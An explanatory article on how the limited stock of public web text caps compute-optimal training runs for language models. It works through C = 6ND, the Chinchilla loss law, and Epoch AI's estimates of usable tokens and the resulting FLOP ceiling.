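# The ceiling on training compute set by the stock of public text

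## What do tokens, parameters and FLOP measure?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of text. Developers measure the effort of training one by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. With more compute, it is usually best to train a larger model on more text, but the supply of public text is limited. The data ceiling is the largest training run that this supply can support when the developer divides compute between model size and amount of text in the best way.

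The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. It puts the stock of public text at around 4e14 tokens, after allowing for poor text and repetition, and the ceiling on training compute at about 5e28 FLOP (a 5 followed by 28 zeros). Two formulas lead from the first number to the second. One gives the compute a training run uses, and the other gives the quality of the resulting model. Both use a few quantities that need defining first.

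### Text: tokens and epochs

A token is the unit of text that a model processes, typically a piece of a word. Villalobos and colleagues ran three common tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, over 1,000 web pages. The average page came to between 621 and 653 tokens, at a little over four characters each. A word on those pages took up 5.5 bytes with its space, so one token is about 0.8 of an English word, or 4 bytes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported fairly similar figures for an older dataset, in which 96 gigabytes of web text held 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 4.2 bytes and 0.7 of a word per token. The rate varies more for text unlike English prose. GPT-4's tokenizer averages 4.3 characters per token on books but only about 2.2 on mathematics problems.

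Villalobos and colleagues sampled books that averaged 587,000 characters, or roughly 140,000 tokens. They also imagined typists who write 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. If one of these typists worked every day of the year, they would produce 7 million words, or about 9 million tokens. The worked example below uses 1.4 trillion tokens, which is ten million of those books, or a year's output from 160,000 of those typists.

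An epoch is one full pass over the training text. Developers usually train for one to four epochs, but the number can vary by source. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla, a model trained at the AI company DeepMind, was trained on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but only 13 percent of the GitHub code in its dataset.

Because a model can be trained on the same text more than once, tokens have to be counted in several ways. The raw stock is all public human-written text on the indexed web, before any filtering. Unique tokens (U) are those left after a developer removes duplicates and poor text, each counted once. Processed tokens are all the tokens the model is trained on, including repeats. Effective tokens (D) are the number of fresh tokens that would improve the model as much as the processed tokens do. The rest of this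 section assumes that the model is trained on each unique token exactly once, which makes the unique, processed and effective counts equal. It does not cover how much less useful repeated text is than fresh text.

### The model: parameters and loss

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and N is the number of parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The space they take up depends on the number format, as EleutherAI, an open research group, explains in its guide to the arithmetic of these models. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that encode the vocabulary from N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them, but the difference is small for large models.

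A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters on each token, called its active parameters. The formulas that follow are for dense models.

Loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the right token. Loss values depend on the tokenizer, so losses measured with different tokenizers can't be compared directly.

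### The cost of training

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. It is an amount of work. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed.) The usual estimate of training compute, which goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, is

C = 6ND

or 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token. The 6 has two parts. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, and each parameter multiplies one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP, a figure that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also gives for many common types of layer. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters. It needs two results at each parameter: how the error responds to the parameter itself, and how the error responds to the number that came in, because the layer before needs this for its own correction.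 Each result again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs 4. The textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, goes through this count matrix by matrix.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9e23, or about 6e23 FLOP

A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need almost nineteen years to train Chinchilla. Frontier runs have since become much larger. In Epoch AI's data, the first model with an estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP, or 170 times Chinchilla's total, is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The proposed ceiling of 5e28 FLOP is about 85,000 times Chinchilla's total.

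The main omission from 6ND is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same passage. These comparisons require operations but involve no parameters of their own, and each token needs more of them in a longer passage. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of attention operations to all other operations is the length of the passage in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). Chinchilla's width is 8,192, so attention would add about 2 percent to the operations for passages of 2,000 tokens and double them at around 98,000. The table of operations per layer in Epoch AI's documentation includes twice as many for the comparisons, which lowers the doubling point to about 49,000 tokens.

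The formula 6ND works well for passages of a few thousand tokens but poorly for training on whole books at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues did a fuller count that included attention for six models with up to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The formula covers only the training run, not the compute needed to use the model afterwards.

### The loss law

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of text or the compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a researcher can fit the curve to small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model, because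 the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form that the ceiling calculation relies on:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the lowest loss the formula allows. Text is partly unpredictable because the preceding words rarely determine the next one, and no amount of compute removes that. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by having too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to measured losses. The exponents a and b determine how fast the second and third terms shrink. With a near 0.35, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth and leaves the third unchanged.

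Since C = 6ND, doubling the parameters on a fixed compute budget halves the number of training tokens. The original fitting routine for the law had stopped too early, so *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted it to 240 data points recovered from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' plots. The example below uses the refitted constants, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Each row uses Chinchilla's 5.9e23 FLOP.

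| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |

The model in the first row has too little text for its size, while the one in the last row is too small to make full use of its text. Loss varies only slightly around the best split between parameters and tokens, but each further reduction takes a lot of compute at this scale. Under the same law, a run with about half the compute and a good split would match the loss of either outer row.

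A split between parameters and tokens is called compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for its compute budget. Suppose a developer adds 1 percent to the parameters and takes 1 percent off the tokens, which leaves the compute unchanged. The size term falls by about *a* percent and the text term rises by about *b* percent. This lowers the loss as long as *a* × (size term) is larger than *b* × (text term), so the loss is lowest when the two products are equal. Because *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the two terms are then nearly equal as well, as in the middle row. They have to stay nearly equal as the budget grows. If a developer put all the new compute into parameters, the text term would stay the same and soon make up most of the avoidable loss, and the same would happen with the size term if all the new compute went into text. With equal exponents, N and D each grow as the square root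 of C, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

The square-root rule fixes how fast text must grow but not how much text a model of a given size needs. That amount depends on the constants, and researchers summarise it as tokens per parameter, k = D/N.

The early advice, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, was to use a tenfold increase in compute for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so k, the number of tokens per parameter, was between 1 and 2.

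Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question with more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and text in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size that gave the lowest loss for each. Finally, they fitted the loss law. With all three methods, they found that model size and the amount of text should grow at roughly equal rates. They attributed the disagreement with the earlier work largely to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the corrections to the model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be.

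The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is inferred from the first method's projections, which pair 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, 10 billion with 205 billion, and 1 trillion with 21.2 trillion. Chinchilla, the model used as the test, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times the text with about the same compute. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

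That is good evidence that k should be far above 1 or 2, but weaker evidence that it should be exactly 20, and later studies have disputed the number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that 20 is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer to overtrain it, which means using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because the resulting model is smaller and cheaper to run.

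The rule also has to be extrapolated far beyond the runs used to check it. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest projection is a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 216 trillion tokens, using 1.3e28 FLOP. That is within a factor of four of the proposed ceiling, and more than 20,000 times the compute of Chinchilla, the largest run they used to check the rule. They saw a slight bend in their data at high compute, and took it as a sign that the best models at large budgets may be smaller than the rule implies, with more text for each parameter.

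## How does a stock of text become a compute ceiling?

If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, the amount of text determines the model size, and the two together determine the training compute. Most of the uncertainty in the compute ceiling comes from the count of effective tokens, because compute grows with the square of that count.

### The formula

The starting point is C = 6ND, the usual estimate of training compute. A developer who has D tokens and keeps to k tokens per parameter can train a model with N = D/k parameters. Putting D/k in place of N gives

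C = 6D²/k

With k = 20, this becomes C = 0.3D². For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 5.9e23 FLOP, the same answer as before.

Training compute grows with the square of the text supply. If the supply doubles, the model has twice as many tokens to process. At a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens, it should also have twice as many parameters, so each token takes twice as much compute. Training therefore takes four times as much compute.

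This ceiling applies only to compute-optimal runs. Below a budget of 6D²/k, the best split between parameters and tokens uses only part of the stock. At 6D²/k it uses the whole stock, and above that it needs more text than exists. For example, a compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, roughly twice the 400 trillion in the best-known estimate. A developer could still spend that compute on a larger model or on more passes over the same text, but would get less improvement per FLOP than with new text.

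Villalobos and colleagues rearrange the same relation as D = √(20C/6) to predict how much text future runs would need. They also use it to estimate the dataset size of models whose developers kept it secret. Estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5e25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens if their developers trained them compute-optimally.

Compute grows as exactly the square of the text only if the two exponents in the loss law are equal. With the refitted values, which differ slightly, it would grow as the power 2.05. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the stock itself. If an estimate of the stock is 10 percent too low, the ceiling will be 19 percent too low, and if the stock is wrong by a factor of 10, the ceiling will be wrong by a factor of 100. An error in k has a smaller effect because k is not squared, so doubling k halves the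 ceiling.

The compute ceiling grows with the square of the stock, so a revised estimate of the stock changes the ceiling by a larger factor. In the 2022 edition of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. They raised this to about 300 trillion in 2024 because newer research had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that models can learn from several passes over the same text. At k = 20, this thirtyfold increase raises the ceiling 900 times, from 3e25 to 2.7e28 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, used about 4e25 FLOP, which is already above the ceiling implied by the first estimate.

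### Why 300 trillion and 400 trillion both appear

The published ceiling of about 5e28 FLOP comes from a stock of 4e14, or 400 trillion, effective tokens:

0.3 × (4e14)² = 4.8e28

The corresponding model has 20 trillion parameters. The summary that Villalobos and colleagues published in June 2024 opens with a different stock, 300 trillion tokens, but gives the ceiling of 5e28 a few paragraphs later. Putting 300 trillion into the formula gives 2.7e28, a little over half the published ceiling. A ceiling of 5e28 requires about 408 trillion tokens.

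The two figures probably describe the stock in different years. The 300 trillion is an estimate for the time of writing, while the 400 trillion is a projection for the year in which the largest training run would use the whole stock (median estimate 2028). Villalobos and colleagues assumed the stock grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. Epoch AI later put the rate at about 7 percent, and four years of growth at that rate would turn 300 trillion into 393 trillion. Rounding may also explain some of the difference, since the summary describes the 300 trillion only as an order of magnitude.

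The ceiling depends only weakly on the year in which the largest training run reaches the whole stock. To estimate that year, Villalobos and colleagues had to forecast how fast developers' datasets would grow, and they averaged two quite different projections. Calculating the ceiling requires only the size of the stock. If the largest run reached the whole stock a year later than they expected, the stock would be about 7 percent larger and the ceiling about 14 percent higher.

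The size of the stock is much more uncertain. The 90 percent interval around the estimate of 300 trillion tokens runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which at k = 20 puts the ceiling between 3e27 and 3e29 FLOP. This range reflects only uncertainty about the amount of text, because the calculation holds k fixed at 20.

The calculation also uses D loosely. In the formula, D should count every token the model processes, including repeats, but the 400 trillion figure counts effective tokens, which already include the benefit of repeating data. A developer who reached 400 trillion effective tokens by repeating a smaller dataset would have to process more than 400 trillion tokens, so training a model of the same size would take more than 4.8e28 FLOP. The published ceiling is therefore best read as the compute for an equivalent run that uses 400 trillion fresh tokens once each.

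### A second route to the ceiling

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of four things that might limit training runs up to 2030: electric power, chip production, data and latency (the delays that add up because a model's layers must run one after another). The largest training datasets known at the time held about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, roughly 30 times as much. Thirty times the text supports a model 30 times larger, so compute can grow 900 times (30 × 30), to "up to 8e28 FLOP".

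It isn't obvious what the 900 multiplies. Llama 3.1 405B, the study's own example of a frontier run, used 4e25 FLOP, and 900 times that is only 3.6e28. The base has to be a compute-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens, which would train a model of 750 billion parameters with 6.75e25 FLOP. Multiplying this by 900 gives 6.1e28. The rest of the gap is rounding, because 500 divided by 15 is 33.3, and the square of 33.3 is about 1,100. In a note, the researchers skip the ratio and multiply directly:

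6 × 25 trillion parameters × 500 trillion tokens = 7.5e28

This is C = 6D²/k again, with a stock of 500 trillion. (The study's opening summary gives the 500 trillion as words, but the calculation uses tokens. If they really were words, the stock would be about 625 trillion tokens and the ceiling about 1.2e29.)

In its median estimate, Epoch AI adjusts the stock of 500 trillion deduplicated tokens for both quality and repetition. Dividing by 5 to discount poor text leaves 100 trillion usable tokens, and multiplying by 5 to account for repeated epochs brings the effective stock back to 500 trillion.

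The usable share of the text and the gain from repeating it cancel out only at their median values. In the June paper, Villalobos and colleagues allowed the usable share to range from 10 to 40 percent and the gain from repetition to range from 3 to 5 times. The least favourable combination turns 500 trillion tokens into 150 trillion, which would put the ceiling at 6.8e27 FLOP. The most favourable turns them into 1,000 trillion, which would put it at 3e29 FLOP.

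The 8e28 figure does not independently confirm 5e28, because both calculations use nearly the same estimate of the indexed web (510 trillion tokens in June and about 500 trillion in August) and the same formula with the same k. The calculations differ in two ways. The adjustments for quality and repetition reduce the June stock to about 300 trillion but leave the August stock at 500 trillion. The June ceiling also includes several years of growth in the stock, which the August ceiling omits.

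These two differences partly offset each other. Without growth in either calculation, the June ceiling would be 2.7e28 and the August ceiling 7.5e28, almost a factor of three apart. Including growth only in the June figure shrinks the gap to a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow by 50 percent by 2030 but considered this minor and left it out of the worked example. The effect on compute isn't that minor, because compute scales with the square of the stock. Growth of 50 percent would multiply the August ceiling by 2.25, raising it to about 1.7e29.

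The August study also lets us compare text with the other limits on a training run. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 chip production would allow runs of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, and that power for a network of data centres across the United States would allow 2e28 to 2e30. Latency would not limit runs below 3e30. From these estimates, the researchers judged that runs of about 2e29 FLOP were likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit reached.

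That ranking depends on counting images, video and audio as data along with text, which led the researchers to put the data limit at 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. With public text alone and k = 20, the limit is 8e28 FLOP, less than half of the 2e29 FLOP they thought feasible under the other constraints. On those numbers, a developer who used only public text and wanted to stay compute-optimal would run short of text before power or chips.

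### The distance from the largest known run

An Epoch AI summary page that was online in September 2026 lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. The ceiling of 5e28 FLOP is about 100 times larger.

There is a newer and higher estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts its training at a total of nearly 1e27 operations, which would make the ceiling a little over 50 times larger than Astra's training compute. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that a New York Times feature gives the same figure. It is an outside estimate, because the large AI companies don't publish their training details.

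The figure is at least plausible. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra came out of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia H100, an older chip, has a peak of 2e15 operations per second in an 8-bit format, of which training uses about 40 percent. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about 145 days to perform 1e27 operations. That falls within the two to nine months that Epoch AI expects large runs to last, and newer chips would need less time. Reaching 5e28 in the same 145 days would take five million H100s.

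The comparison with the ceiling is not exact. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, "training compute" means the compute of a model's final training run, excluding the experiments that led up to it. That run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. In later stages, known as post-training, developers refine its behaviour and improve its programming and mathematics. The data ceiling applies only to pre-training, while the total for Astra, as Internazionale describes it, covers both. If post-training took a large share of the total, the real gap is correspondingly wider than 50.

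The next table sets the estimates of the stock beside both runs, with k = 20 throughout.

| Effective tokens | Where the figure comes from | Model size (parameters) | Ceiling (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Low end of the June 2024 interval | 5 trillion | 3e27 | 6 | 3 |
| 300 trillion | June 2024 headline | 15 trillion | 2.7e28 | 54 | 27 |
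| 400 trillion | Projected stock for 2028 | 20 trillion | 4.8e28 | 96 | 48 |
| 500 trillion | August 2024 study | 25 trillion | 7.5e28 | 150 | 75 |
| 1,000 trillion | High end of the June 2024 interval | 50 trillion | 3e29 | 600 | 300 |

The last column rounds Astra's total up to 1e27. All the multiples would be smaller for overtrained models. Villalobos and colleagues give a ceiling of about 6e27 for models trained on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

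The gap is also much narrower when measured in text. Because compute grows as the square of the text, a run with a hundredth of the ceiling's compute needs a tenth of the text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 5e26 FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens, and one trained with 1e27 FLOP would need about 58 trillion. The larger run would use about a fiftieth of the compute at the ceiling but about a seventh of the projected stock of 400 trillion tokens. These amounts assume the 20-to-1 ratio, and the developers may have used quite different ones.

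If the true stock is at the low end of the interval, the ceiling would be only three times Astra's estimated training compute. A run at that ceiling would need about 1.7 times as much text as a run of Astra's size needs under the rule.

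## How much usable public text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues based their ceiling on a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens on web pages that search engines index. They judged 10 to 40 percent of that text good enough for training.

The 95 percent interval for the raw stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the stock, the compute ceiling at the top of that interval is about 260 times the ceiling at the bottom.

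### From web pages to tokens

The raw stock comes from three numbers:

raw tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

| Factor | Point estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on the indexed web | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |

The text per page comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation's free archive of web pages. Its average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. (Whole pages are 10 to 20 times larger because they also contain code and scripts.)

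The published estimate of 510 trillion tokens is 17 percent higher than the product of the point estimates, 437.5 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave each of the three factors a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), drew random values from all three, and took the median of the results. That median would also be 437.5 trillion if each distribution had its median at the point estimate. But a log-normal distribution that fits the interval of 2 to 5 bytes per token has its median at √(2 × 5), or about 3.2 bytes, which is below the point estimate. Fewer bytes per token means more tokens, so this change alone raises the total to about 550 trillion. The interval for pages also raises the total, because its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is near 350 billion. A simulation that follows the intervals even partly will therefore give more than 437.5 trillion, which probably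 explains the difference. The higher figure raises the ceiling on training compute by 36 percent.

The figure of 4 bytes per token suits English. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the same value for mostly English collections, but only about 45 percent of Common Crawl pages are in English. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports 4.85 bytes per token with a tokenizer built for Romanian, and notes that an English-centred vocabulary gives a substantially different count for the same document. The stock in tokens therefore depends partly on the tokenizer. Going from 4 bytes per token to 3 would raise the calculated ceiling by 78 percent for the same text, but most of that gain may not be real, because the best number of tokens per parameter would probably change as well.

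As a separate check on page length, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from the 200 billion documents Common Crawl had collected before 2023. That is 1,200 tokens per document, while the factors in the table imply 1,750. The extraction method may account for much of the difference. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files include navigation menus and ads, and Li and colleagues used a stricter extraction program. At 1,200 tokens per page, 250 billion pages would hold 300 trillion tokens, and the compute ceiling would be a little under half the ceiling for 437.5 trillion tokens.

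### Counting pages through Google

The number of pages adds far more uncertainty to the estimate than the other two factors. If the errors in the three factors are independent, it accounts for about 87 percent of the variance in the estimate on a logarithmic scale. It is also the only one of the three that nobody outside a search company can measure directly.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from its search results. They picked 100 words, ranging from frequent to rare, and measured how common each one is in RefinedWeb, a collection of cleaned web pages built by Penedo and colleagues. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears in one of every 1,000 RefinedWeb pages and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages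 and a mean of 330 billion.

The interval of 100 to 1,200 billion shows how much the estimates from single words vary. Averaging over many words removes much of that variation, but not errors that affect every word in the same way, and there are several possible sources of such errors.

One source of uncertainty is the search result counts, which Villalobos and colleagues took from Google's API. The API reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. Using the search page's counts would halve the estimated number of pages and cut the ceiling on training compute to a quarter. The method provides no way to tell which count is more accurate.

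Language is another source of error. The method assumes that words are as common in Google's index as in the reference collection, RefinedWeb, which contains only English. Villalobos and colleagues found that drift in word frequencies between 2013 and 2021 changed the estimate by less than 10 percent. The share of English on the web is less certain. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet puts it at around 20 percent, compared with 45 percent in Common Crawl. If the lower figure is right, the web could be 2.25 times larger than the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues considered this too small to change their conclusions, which is reasonable for a forecast of the year in which text runs out, but it would raise the compute ceiling by a factor of five.

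Google's index may also not track the size of the web at all. Estimates made with this method show no steady growth in the index over the past decade, even though people kept publishing new pages. Dead links may explain part of this, since most studies find that between 2 and 16 percent of links break each year. Google may also hold its index at a roughly fixed size and drop the least useful pages as better ones appear. In that case, the method measures how many pages Google chooses to keep. Villalobos and colleagues expected the index to match the indexed web only to within a factor of 2 to 5, which makes the compute ceiling uncertain by a factor of 4 to 25.

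Other counts of Google's index leave its size uncertain. The study that introduced the method, by van den Bosch and colleagues, found tens of billions of pages between 2006 and 2015. A 2024 article by C. Shepard, which Villalobos and colleagues list in their references, puts the index at 400 billion documents. Using that figure would raise the ceiling on training compute by a factor of about 2.6.

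### A floor and an upper bound

Common Crawl gives a lower but more reliable figure, because anyone can download the archive and count its pages. It has about 75 billion distinct addresses. At 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, these hold about 130 trillion tokens before filtering, with a published interval of 100 to 260 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues describe the archive as having over 250 billion pages, the same number as their estimate for Google's index, but that total counts an address again each time the crawler returns to it.

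If a developer could use only Common Crawl, the median adjustments for quality and repetition would again cancel out, leaving an effective stock of 130 trillion tokens. The ceiling would be 5e27 FLOP, a tenth of the published figure. The other nine-tenths depends on pages missing from Common Crawl, which a developer would have to collect independently. Educating Silicon, a blog that has published its own estimate of the world's text, notes that Common Crawl has had only about $4 million in funding over 15 years. Google and Microsoft's Bing have more complete indexes, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers.

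More recent counts cover Common Crawl rather than the whole web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive has over 300 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, and probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens. This is again a count before filtering, and many of the new captures may be of old addresses. For the whole stock, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto still cite the 2024 paper in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), with a range of 200 to 500 trillion tokens. They also expect the share of AI-generated text in Common Crawl to grow, so newer pages would contain less human writing on average.

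To get an upper bound, Villalobos and colleagues used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this to other years by the number of internet users and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. The public stock should be smaller, because that total includes posts on closed platforms that search engines can't reach. The bound is also rough, because the calculation assumes that the average user has always written as much as in 2024.

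### The share worth training on

Much of the web is spam, menus, lists of keywords and copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable, based on two filtering experiments from 2023.

In the first, Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl, mostly with simple rules. They blocked fraudulent and adult sites, extracted the main text of each page, and dropped pages that weren't clearly in English. This left 48 percent of the documents. Removing machine-generated spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons reduced that to 23 percent, and removing duplicates roughly halved the rest. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which describes models trained on this text, puts the final share at about 12 percent. About 5 trillion English tokens remained, and models trained on them alone outperformed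 models trained on The Pile, a popular mix of web text, books and papers.

The figure of 12 percent is too low for a stock that includes every language, because the largest single cut removed pages for not being in English. About half of the pages that passed the language check also passed the quality rules, and about a quarter remained after deduplication. If other languages have a similar share of good text, the usable share is between a quarter and a half. It is probably closer to a quarter, because the figure of 510 trillion tokens includes each address only once, but different addresses often hold the same text. Penedo and colleagues give licences, reused templates and plagiarism as examples of such repeated text.

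(Villalobos and colleagues describe the filtering step in this experiment as a cut of around 30 percent. Penedo and colleagues themselves report that it removed around half of the documents that had reached it.)

According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of *When Less is More*, Marion and colleagues (2023) started with Common Crawl text that ordinary filters had already cut to 20 percent of its original size. They scored each document by its perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, and trained models on different fractions. They got the best result by discarding half the text, leaving 10 percent of the original. Adding the discarded half back seemed to have no advantage over repeating the 10 percent they had kept.

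These two experiments are weak evidence for a 95 percent interval, but 10 to 40 percent is a sensible reading of them. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 20 percent. Keeping 10, 20 or 40 percent of the 510 trillion raw tokens would leave 51, 102 or 204 trillion unique ones. If a model trains on each token once, the corresponding ceilings are 8e26, 3e27 and 1.2e28 FLOP.

### Counts made after filtering

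Educating Silicon reached a similar total by instead adding up the text that seems worth using. It starts with FineWeb, a filtered collection of English text from Common Crawl with 15 trillion tokens. Since 45 percent of Common Crawl is in English, the other languages should supply about 18 trillion more. Other public sources are surprisingly small. Every distinct book in the world would come to about 21 trillion tokens, US federal court documents to 2.7 trillion, academic articles to 1 trillion, and public code to 0.8 trillion. Educating Silicon puts the upper limit for public text at 40 to 90 trillion tokens in English and 100 to 200 trillion across all languages.

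That range is consistent with the 102 trillion from Villalobos and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the total is an allowance for good web pages outside Common Crawl. The author calls the reasoning behind that allowance "extremely crude", and added these pages only after readers corrected the first version of the post. FineWeb also keeps many duplicates on purpose, because its developers found that removing them all made their models worse. Without duplicates, it would shrink to 3 or 4 trillion tokens.

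The next table converts each count into a ceiling with the formula C = 0.3D². The formula doesn't count repeated passes over the same text, so a filtered count of about 100 trillion gives a ceiling of 3e27 rather than the published 5e28.

| What the count covers | Source | Tokens | Filtered? | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, each address once | Villalobos and colleagues | 130 trillion | Before | 5.1e27 |
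| Common Crawl to the end of 2022, with repeat captures | Li and colleagues | 240 trillion | Before | 1.7e28 |
| Indexed web | Villalobos and colleagues | 510 trillion | Before | 7.8e28 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | Villalobos and colleagues | 3,100 trillion | Before | 2.9e30 |
| Indexed web, 20 percent usable | Villalobos and colleagues | 102 trillion | After | 3.1e27 |
| Public text in English | Educating Silicon | 40 to 90 trillion | After | 4.8e26 to 2.4e27 |
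| Public text in all languages | Educating Silicon | 100 to 200 trillion | After | 3e27 to 1.2e28 |

The unfiltered rows count spam the same as good prose, so they are upper limits on the usable text in their part of the web.

### What a strict filter does to the ceiling

Since 2023, some developers have filtered much more strictly than the 10 to 40 percent range allows. Li and colleagues set up a public contest in selecting training text from their pool of 240 trillion tokens. Their own entry, DCLM-Baseline, first applies the RefinedWeb rules and removes duplicates. A small classifier then scores each remaining document by how closely it resembles either instructions paired with answers or popular explanations from a Reddit forum. Keeping only the top-scoring 10 percent of these documents leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool.

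Other papers give somewhat different shares for the same filter. Mohri and colleagues measured 2.1 percent on a small sample of the pool. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, quote 2.4 percent, but their figure for the pool, 280 trillion tokens, doesn't match the original paper. The next table applies several shares to the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens, assuming that repetition makes the text worth five times as much.

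| Usable share | Unique tokens | Effective tokens | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 percent | 8 trillion | 40 trillion | 4.9e26 |
| 2.4 percent | 12 trillion | 61 trillion | 1.1e27 |
| 10 percent | 51 trillion | 255 trillion | 2e28 |
| 20 percent | 102 trillion | 510 trillion | 7.8e28 |
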